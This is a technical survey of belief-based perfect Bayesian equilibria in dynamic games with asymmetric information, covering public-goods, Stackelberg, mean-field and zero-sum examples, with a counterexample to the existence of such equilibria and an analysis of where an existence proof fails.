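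Suppose the low-cost player privately decides never to contribute in the first round. An ordinary maximisation would put this plan into F. Not contributing would then reveal nothing, so the probability of high costs would stay at 0.1 and the rival would no longer be sure to contribute in the second round. The plan would appear to earn only (2/3) × 1.8 + (1/3) × 0.8 = 1.47. But the rival doesn't know about the plan and still raises the probability of high costs to 0.3, so the plan actually earns 1.6.

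The set of equilibria also depends on the rule for updating beliefs after a surprise, as Vasal and colleagues note. The two-round game has another equilibrium, in which player 1 never contributes in the first round and player 2 contributes only if low-cost. If player 1 did contribute, that would be a surprise, and the belief about player 1 would stay at 0.1. A low-cost player 1 then earns 1.6 by contributing and 1.7 by not contributing. If player 2 instead took the surprise as proof of high costs, a low-cost player 1 would earn 1.78 by contributing, and the equilibrium would fail. That interpretation would be odd, but Bayes' rule allows it. One well-known alternative rule, the *intuitive criterion*, gives probability zero to types that public information can exclude.

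### What a bounded solution guarantees

Vasal and colleagues prove that if (A′) and (B′) have a solution in which every V_i is bounded, the strategies and beliefs generated forward from it are a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the infinite game. After any history, no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that uses all of that player's past types.

The proof is the cut-off argument for infinite state sets, with V as the final payoff, plus one new step. That step uses two facts to show that player i needs to know only the public belief and their own type, even while deviating.

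The first concerns player i's belief about the others' types. In Bayes' rule for the probability of those types given the latest actions, player i's own probability of choosing a_i appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, as does the probability of player i's next type. The public belief is therefore the best estimate of the others' types, whatever player i has been doing. This step requires the types to be independent, because if they were correlated, player i's own past types would contain information about the others' types.

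The second concerns the others' belief about player i. F updates this belief using the equilibrium γ, so the belief depends on player i's action but not on the strategy behind it. Player i therefore faces an ordinary one-person problem, in which the state is (π, τ_i) and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. (A′) is the one-stage condition for this problem, and the rest of the proof is the same as before. If F used the deviating player's own plan instead, the next state would depend on that plan as well as on the action, and the proof would fail.

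The theorem requires a bounded solution but does not guarantee that one exists. *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* leaves the question of which games have one to later work.

### The public-goods game without a last round

Vasal and colleagues solved the system numerically for the infinite-horizon public-goods game by discretizing the beliefs on a grid. They used discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.95, and every solution they found is symmetric between the two players.

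When δ = 0, only the current round matters. High-cost players never contribute, and a low-cost player leaves the contribution to the rival if the rival probably has low costs too.

With δ = 0.5 and 0.95, players also consider what their actions will reveal. A low-cost player who seems likely to have high costs refuses to contribute for a wider range of beliefs about the rival, because refusing maintains the false impression and may force the rival to contribute. Even a high-cost player contributes when the rival probably has high costs too and the player seems likely to have low costs. Vasal and colleagues interpret this as coordination, because a loss of 0.2 now may be worthwhile if it leads to rounds in which the rival contributes and the player gains 1.

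They also simulated how the beliefs evolve with δ = 0.95. From almost every starting belief, the players learned or nearly learned each other's types within a few rounds.

To measure how well the players coordinate, Vasal and colleagues multiplied the values by 1−δ, which turns them into rewards per round, and compared them with two benchmarks for players of the same type. With full coordination, exactly one player contributes in each round, and each does so half the time. With no coordination, the players contribute independently, both with the probability that maximizes their reward.

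| Player's type | Reported value per round, δ = 0.95 | Full coordination | No coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost (0.2) | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| High cost (1.2) | 0.3 to 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The ranges are supposed to cover all beliefs in the square. Vasal and colleagues conclude that the players come close to the best possible reward even though they can communicate only through their actions.

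But a solution on a grid does not show that (A′) and (B′) hold everywhere, because it checks them at only finitely many beliefs, up to some numerical error. The next belief usually falls between grid points, where the value must be estimated from neighbouring points. If the true value function jumps there, the estimate can be far off however small the error is on the grid. Small errors at every belief would still give an approximate equilibrium, but a grid does not test every belief. Neither paper that reports this example gives the grid spacing or the size of the remaining error. The calculation also cannot rule out other solutions.

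One can check the figures by hand at the edges of the square. Suppose everyone is certain that player 2 has high costs. Types never change, and under the rule for surprises even an unexpected contribution leaves the belief unchanged. Contributing would lower player 2's payoff now and change nothing later, so player 2 never contributes. Player 1 can then earn at most 0.8 per round with low costs and 0 with high costs. Both are below the reported ranges, which start at 0.865 and 0.3.

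A similar problem arises when everyone knows that both players have low costs. The belief can no longer change, so each round is the same one-stage game. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.8 and earns 0.8.

The reported ranges therefore cannot describe an exact solution on the whole square. They might be accurate in the middle, but the simulated beliefs move towards the corners, where the players know each other's types. Exact calculation of the two-round game confirms that players have an incentive to hide low costs. The evidence that signalling brings players close to full coordination is much weaker.

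### A leader who commits

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. Security agencies such as the US Coast Guard have used single-round versions in which the leader defends a target and the follower attacks it. *Stochastic Stackelberg games* (Vasal, 2020) extends the belief-based system to a leader and a follower who meet repeatedly and both have private types.

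The main change is in the belief update. The follower sees the leader's strategy, so if the leader considers a different prescription, the follower will interpret the leader's actions by the new one. The leader's candidate prescription therefore does enter F. The follower's deviations still do not, since the leader cannot see them. For each belief, the solution has three parts:

1. For every prescription the leader might choose, find a prescription for the follower that is a best reply when F uses both of them. This is a fixed-point problem, as in (A′).
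2. Choose the leader's prescription to maximise the leader's payoff, taking into account both the follower's reply and the effect on the belief.
3. Require the value functions of both players to equal the payoffs that result.

Vasal's example has a defender with no private information, an attacker with two permanent types, and δ = 0.6. If the attacker is known to be of the first type, the payoffs in each round are as follows, with the defender's first.

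| | Attacker chooses A1 | Attacker chooses A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses D1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender chooses D2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

D1 is always better for the defender, whatever the attacker does, so without commitment the attacker responds with A1 and the defender gets 2. If the defender commits to D2, the attacker prefers A2 and the defender gets 3. The defender can get almost 3.67 by committing to a mixture, because the attacker prefers A2 as long as the probability of D1 is below 2/3.

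Vasal solved the game numerically and reports that both players' equilibrium strategies are pure and jump at certain beliefs. Pure strategies cannot be optimal at the belief just described, because the attacker's type is certain and permanent there. The belief therefore never changes, and no future gain could offset the loss from not playing the better mixture. This solution, too, is unreliable at the edge of the set of beliefs.

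### A very large population

A public belief becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of players, because it needs a separate distribution for each. *Mean-field games* replace the individual rivals with the distribution of types in a very large population of identical players. Vasal (2019), in *Markov perfect equilibria in non-stationary mean-field games*, assumes that each player observes their own type τ and the fraction z(τ) of the population with each type. The joint system becomes

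γ(·|τ) maximises the expected value of r(τ,a,z) + δ V(φ(z,γ), τ'),

V(z,τ) = the same expected value when the player uses γ.

Since all players are alike, there is only one value function and one prescription for each z. The function φ gives the next distribution when everyone uses γ. As with F, the γ inside φ stays fixed while a player considers deviating, though for a different reason. The others may well notice the deviation, but one player in a huge population cannot change the population's distribution. Earlier work often assumed that the population had already settled and that players ignored its current state. In Vasal's version, players respond to the distribution they observe.

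The example is a computer network whose nodes are healthy or infected. A healthy node that does nothing becomes infected with probability 0.9, and an infected node that does nothing stays infected. Any node can repair, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 and makes it healthy in the next period. An infected node loses 0.2 plus z, where z is now the infected fraction of the network. The discount factor is 0.9. In Vasal's numerical solution, nodes repair at least as often when more of the network is healthy.

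This system can also be solved exactly by hand. Let D be the advantage of being healthy rather than infected in the next period. An infected node should repair if 0.9D exceeds the repair cost of 0.5, which means D is above 0.556. A healthy node may escape infection without a repair, so it should repair only if 0.9 × 0.9D exceeds 0.5, which means D is above 0.617.

Suppose that in the next period all infected nodes repair and healthy nodes are indifferent about repairing. Both kinds of node then have the same prospects from then on, except for the infected node's immediate loss. So D = 0.2 + z', where z' is the infected fraction in the next period, and healthy nodes are indifferent now if z' = 0.417. This gives the following solution.

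| Infected now (z) | Infected nodes repair with probability | Healthy nodes repair with probability | Infected next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 54% | 1 | 1 − 0.464/(1−z) | 41.7% |
| 54% to 60% | 1 | 0 | 90% of the nodes now healthy |
| above 60% | 0.1 + 0.544/z | 0 | 35.6% |

The infected fraction in the next period is always below 54%, the level at which healthy nodes are indifferent, so the formula for D holds in every row. The repair probabilities match the pattern in Vasal's numerical solution. Nodes repair more when the network is healthy because healthy nodes are the ones about to catch the infection, and an infection costs more when many nodes have it.

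Within two periods the infected fraction reaches 41.7% and stays there, with about a fifth of the healthy nodes repairing in each period. The average cost is then about 0.53 per node per period. If the nodes together held the infected fraction at 18%, the average cost would be about 0.47. No node has a reason to help do this, since its own repair leaves φ unchanged.

In Vasal's model, the population's future is predictable once everyone's strategy is fixed. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies players who know only a set containing the transition probabilities, and who maximise their payoff under the worst case in that set. The population distribution is then random even when strategies are fixed, so players need to observe it, and both values and strategies depend on the player's own state and the current distribution.

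Liang and colleagues show that a strategy is an equilibrium exactly when it passes a one-stage test, as in games without this uncertainty. They use Kakutani's theorem to prove that stationary equilibria exist when the number of players is finite. They also show that a mean-field equilibrium in continuous strategies is an approximate equilibrium for a large enough finite population. Conversely, if equilibria of larger and larger finite games converge, their limit is a mean-field equilibrium. This is only an indirect way to show that a mean-field equilibrium exists, because the finite-game equilibria must first converge. They also solve a two-state example in closed form.

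## 2015 to 2026: whether the belief-based equations have a solution

Vasal and colleagues proved that a bounded solution of (A′) and (B′) is an equilibrium, but they left open whether a solution always exists. Every finite game whose players remember what they have seen has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but that equilibrium may use the whole public history, so it need not be structured, or belief-based. For several years researchers hoped to prove that a belief-based equilibrium always exists. They mostly studied games with a last stage, where (A′) must have a solution at every step of the backward recursion. However, a game with only two moves turned out to have no belief-based equilibrium.

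### Two kinds of jump

Fink's proof for observed states relies on continuity. If an opponent changes a mixed action slightly, the probabilities of the next states change slightly, and the value of each state stays the same. With public beliefs, the prescriptions γ enter the update F, so a change in strategy moves the next state itself. If a player's payoff jumps as a result, the graph of best replies may not be closed, in which case Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Vasal and colleagues name Bayes' rule and the value functions as possible causes of such jumps.

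Under Bayes' rule, a belief can jump when the probability of an action rises from zero to even a tiny positive number. Suppose a player in the public-goods game has high costs with probability 0.1 and never contributes, whatever the cost. If the player contributes anyway, the belief that costs are high stays at 0.1. If only the low-cost type contributed, with probability one in a million, a contribution would prove low costs and the belief would fall to 0. If only the high-cost type contributed with that probability, the belief would rise to 1.

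Value functions can jump as beliefs change. In the last round of the two-round version, suppose player 2 is known to have low costs. If player 1 has high costs with probability just below 0.2, both players randomise, and a low-cost player 1 expects a payoff of 0.8. At 0.2, player 2 contributes for certain, and the low-cost player 1's value rises to 1.

Choosing differently among the last-round equilibria would not remove every jump. If player 1 has high costs with probability 0.5, a low-cost player 1 contributes when player 2's probability of high costs is above 0.2 but not when it is below. The value of a high-cost player 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5 as that probability rises past 0.2.

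Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, found similar jumps in a game between two devices that share a communication channel. Each device can store one packet of data, and only that device knows whether it has one. If both transmit at once, neither packet gets through, and each device may have to drop a new arrival. In the last round, a device with a packet expects a payoff of 0 if the public probability of having a packet is 1/2 for each device. If the public probability that it has a packet reaches 2/3, the other device holds back, and its payoff rises to 1.

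### A condition under which the jumps do no harm

Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition, (E1), for a simple case with two players, two permanent types, two actions (0 and 1), and rewards that do not depend on the rival's type. They take the next stage's value functions as given. The four unknowns are the probabilities that each type of each player chooses action 1. For each type, the gain f from choosing action 1 instead of action 0 depends on all four probabilities, because they determine both the rival's behaviour and the belief update. The best reply is action 1 if f is positive, action 0 if f is negative, and any mix of the two if f is zero.

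(E1) requires that wherever f jumps, either f is zero or it has the same sign there as at all nearby points. If f is zero, every probability is a best reply, so any limit of nearby best replies is also a best reply. If f has the same sign nearby, the best replies are also the same nearby. The graph of best replies is therefore closed, and Kakutani's theorem gives a solution.

Vasal and colleagues acknowledge that the first round of their two-round game violates (E1). One violation is at the equilibrium in which player 1 never contributes in the first round. There, a low-cost player 1 would lose 0.1 by contributing, so f is −0.1. If the high-cost type contributed with a tiny probability and the low-cost type still never did, player 2 would take a contribution as proof of high costs, and f would jump to +0.08. So (E1) is not necessary for a solution, since it fails at this one.

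For games like this one, they suggest checking cases. Each of the four probabilities is 0, 1 or strictly in between, which makes 81 combinations. In the 16 combinations where every probability is 0 or 1, checking the signs of four numbers is enough. The number of cases is 3 to the power of the total number of types, so a game with three players and three types each would have 19,683 cases.

In the infinite-horizon system, the value functions are also unknowns, so even if (E1) held for every belief and some given value functions, that would not prove that (A′) and (B′) have a joint solution.

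### The conjecture

In 2015, Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that belief-based equilibria always exist in their finite-horizon model, which resembles that of Vasal and colleagues but adds public signals about the players' types. The players' strategies may also use a second, *signalling-free* belief, which an observer would hold if the actions had been fixed in advance and so revealed nothing about types.

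They showed that the conjecture holds for any game with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which players act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same belief. It seemed plausible that every game has such an equilibrium, since the beliefs and the players' current types contain everything about the past that affects future rewards. But they pointed out that players can use irrelevant parts of the past to coordinate, as in the repeated prisoners' dilemma, and that the usual existence proof allows for equilibria in which they do this.

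*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) offered an existence proof for all finite-horizon games. In 2023, however, a paper on games between teams by Dengwang Tang, Hamidreza Tavafoghi and colleagues gave a counterexample. Tavafoghi was one of the three people who had proposed the conjecture. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gave a simpler counterexample.

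### Alice and Bob

Alice sees a sign X, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. She picks +1 or −1 and earns a bonus c if she picks +1, where c is between 0 and 1/3. The new state is +1 if her pick matches X and −1 if it does not. Bob sees her pick but neither X nor the new state, and he chooses U or D. Alice then earns another 2 if the new state is +1 and Bob chose U, another 1 if it is −1 and he chose D, and nothing more otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

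| X | Alice picks | New state | Alice's total if Bob chooses U | Alice's total if Bob chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | c + 2 | c |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | c | c + 1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

If Bob believes that the new state is +1 with probability b, he loses 2b on average by choosing U and 1 − b by choosing D. He prefers U if b is below 1/3 and D if b is above 1/3. His expected loss is the smaller of these two losses, and it is largest when b is 1/3, where it equals 2/3. Alice can keep b at 1/3 after either pick by matching X with probability 1/3, whichever sign it is. She then picks +1 half the time, so her expected total is 2/3 + c/2. If c were above 1/3, she would do better to pick +1 every time.

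Alice randomises only if both picks earn the same for each sign. Let β₊ and β₋ be the probabilities that Bob chooses U after +1 and after −1. From the table, the two conditions are

c + 2β₊ = 1 − β₋ when X = +1,

2β₋ = c + 1 − β₊ when X = −1.

The only solution is β₊ = 1/3 − c and β₋ = 1/3 + c.

Tang and colleagues prove that the game has no other equilibrium. One way to show this uses the fact that, in a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy of the other. Bob's strategy randomises after both picks, so every equilibrium strategy of Alice must leave him indifferent after both. Only matching with probability 1/3 does this. Alice's strategy randomises for both signs, so every equilibrium strategy of Bob must satisfy the two equations.

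Bob's belief is 1/3 after either pick, so a rule that depends only on the belief must give U the same probability after both. In equilibrium those probabilities must differ by 2c, so no belief-based equilibrium exists. For example, if Bob chose U with probability 1/3 after both picks, Alice would always pick +1 for the bonus. Bob's belief after +1 would then be 1/2, and he would switch to D. Using the signalling-free belief does not help, because it is 1/2 after both picks.

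When the new state is +1, Alice's value function jumps from 2 down to 0 as Bob's belief passes 1/3. Bayes' rule causes no jump here because Alice uses both picks.

The failure occurs for every prior probability of X = +1 strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, and small changes in the rewards do not remove it. Bob faces the same choice after both picks, so the same belief makes him indifferent each time, and Alice steers him to that belief.

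Approximate belief-based equilibria do exist. Suppose Alice matches X = −1 with probability 1/3 + 0.01 and still matches X = +1 with probability 1/3. Bob's beliefs are then about 0.340 after −1 and 0.337 after +1. Because these beliefs differ, a belief-based rule can prescribe 1/3 + c after one and 1/3 − c after the other. Alice is still indifferent, and Bob would gain less than 0.007 by always choosing D.

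A public random signal gives Levy's eight-player game a stationary solution, but it would not give this game one, because Bob would still respond in the same way on average after either pick. Bob could instead remember Alice's last pick, but no fixed length of memory is enough for all games, because any number of rounds in which neither player has a choice could separate Alice's move from Bob's.

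### Where the 2020 proof fails

Vasal's proof uses the model of Vasal and colleagues, and Alice and Bob's game fits it. Alice's type is the current state, which depends only on the previous state and her pick, and Bob has a single type. The model requires both players to act in every round, but the extra actions can be defined to have no effect on rewards or types. Bob's extra action also does not affect his belief about Alice, so he cannot use that action to store her pick. The theorem would therefore give this game a belief-based equilibrium, but the game has none.

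Vasal first gives every action at least a small probability ε, so that no action is a surprise. Vasal then considers only belief-based profiles, in which players act the same way after any two public histories that lead to the same belief. A fixed-point theorem should give an equilibrium for each ε, and a limit of these equilibria as ε shrinks to zero should be an equilibrium of the original game.

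The error is in the claim that the belief-based profiles form a closed set. For each pair of histories, a belief-based profile must either lead to different beliefs or prescribe the same behaviour after both histories. Vasal shows that the profiles that lead to the same belief form a closed set. But the argument needs the profiles that lead to different beliefs to form a closed set, and they form an open set, which need not contain its limits.

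The approximate equilibria of Alice and Bob's game show that a limit of belief-based profiles need not be belief-based. Suppose Alice's probability of matching X = −1 falls towards 1/3 while everything else stays the same. Each profile in the sequence is belief-based because Bob's two beliefs differ. In the limit the two beliefs are equal, but Bob still acts differently after the two picks, so the limit is not belief-based.

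Glicksberg's theorem also requires the set to be convex, and it is not. If Alice matches X = −1 with probability slightly above 1/3 in one profile and equally far below it in another, both profiles can be belief-based, but their average is not.

### The same failure without a last stage

Tang and colleagues study finite-horizon games, but their example also resolves the infinite-horizon question. In the infinite-horizon version, Alice's type records the date as well as the sign. After Bob's choice it changes to "over" and stays there, and nobody earns anything from then on. The date is common knowledge, so the public belief includes it. Dividing the second-round rewards by δ offsets the discounting.

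The new game has no last stage, but its players earn the same payoffs as in the two-round game. A bounded solution of (A′) and (B′) would give them a belief-based equilibrium, which is impossible. So for every discount factor above 0, there is a game in which the joint system has no bounded solution. The game has only two players with two actions each, five types for Alice and one for Bob.

### Beliefs that strategies cannot affect

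A solution exists if the public belief does not depend on the strategies, an assumption Nayyar and co-authors made in 2014. This holds, for instance, if everyone's private information becomes public one stage later. Actions and chance then determine the next belief, and the prescriptions do not enter F. The public belief behaves like an observed state, so each step of the backward recursion is an ordinary finite game, which has a solution by Nash's theorem.

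Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014), in *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, extended this approach to games with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. If the costs are quadratic and satisfy certain further conditions, there is exactly one belief-based equilibrium, which can be found by solving a sequence of linear equations. They also gave an example with other Nash equilibria that are not belief-based.

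These results concern games with a last stage. When types and actions are finite, a given starting belief can lead to only countably many later beliefs. The infinite-horizon game then also has a stationary equilibrium, by Fink's remark about countably many states.

The 2026 theorem of Liang and colleagues for finite populations covers the infinite horizon for a similar reason. The distribution of a finite population can take only finitely many values, and a change in strategy affects how likely each value is but not which values are possible.

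### Players who ignore their private information

Ouyang and colleagues prove existence for games in which the players' actions do not affect their types and each player's type affects only the others' rewards. Suppose all players ignore their types. Their actions then reveal nothing, and the belief changes in the same way whatever they do, even after an unexpected action. No action affects the future, so each stage is an ordinary game with rewards averaged over the belief, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium. No player gains by using their type, because it does not affect their own rewards.

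The argument also works without a last stage. The beliefs follow a fixed path, and each player's value is the discounted sum of the one-stage payoffs along it. This sum is bounded because the rewards are bounded, so (A′) and (B′) have a bounded solution. But no player signals in this solution, and the argument does not cover the public-goods game, where a player's own cost matters.

### Zero-sum games

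Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, accept that belief-based equilibria may not exist. Their backward procedure for games with hidden actions finds an equilibrium only if each step has a solution. They also review work on zero-sum games with private information. That work relies on such games having a unique value and on each player's equilibrium strategies forming an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other player.

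Vasal cites a 2017 thesis by Tavafoghi as proof that belief-based equilibria exist in zero-sum games. Alice and Bob's game is zero-sum but has no such equilibrium, so the result must rely on assumptions that exclude their game or on a different notion of equilibrium.

Part of the belief-based solution still exists in their game. Bob's expected loss in the second round is the smaller of 2b and 1 − b, which is a continuous function of the belief. One step of backward recursion then gives 2/3 + c/2 as the value of the whole game, so the values can be found without solving for Bob's strategy, as in Shapley's games. Alice's strategy depends only on the belief and her type. The joint system has no solution because it also requires Bob's strategy to be a function of the belief.

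### Summaries that do not depend on strategies

Tang and colleagues prove a general existence theorem by changing what the players may forget. Each player keeps a summary of the past, produced by a rule that does not depend on the players' strategies. A public belief does not qualify, because it depends on those strategies. The summaries are *mutually sufficient* if each player can rely on their own without loss as long as the others rely on theirs. Every finite game with a last stage has an equilibrium in which the players base their actions on such summaries. Two histories with different summaries keep them whatever the strategies, so they cannot merge in the limit as Bob's two beliefs did.

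Mutually sufficient summaries may still lose some equilibria. Suppose player A can take 1 from player B, who then chooses whether A gains 1 or loses 1. B's choice does not affect B's own payoff. If B's summary omits what A did, there is an equilibrium in which A takes the 1 and then gains another 1. But there is no longer an equilibrium in which the threat of a loss deters A from taking it.

Tang and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, *unilaterally sufficient* information, under which a player can rely on a summary no matter what the other players do. If every player's summary meets this condition, the equilibria in which players use only their summaries give the same set of payoffs as all the Nash equilibria.

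In games like those of Vasal and colleagues, a player's current type and all past public actions together meet this stronger condition. Players therefore lose no equilibrium payoffs by forgetting their past types, a result Vasal and colleagues had not shown. Payoffs can be lost only by replacing the past actions with the belief they produce, which eliminates the only equilibrium in Alice and Bob's game.

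Tang and colleagues leave open the extension to infinite horizons, and whether an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist with another summary that depends on strategies, as the public belief does. Strategies based on a record of all past actions would not be stationary in any useful sense, because the record grows at every stage and the players never return to the same state.
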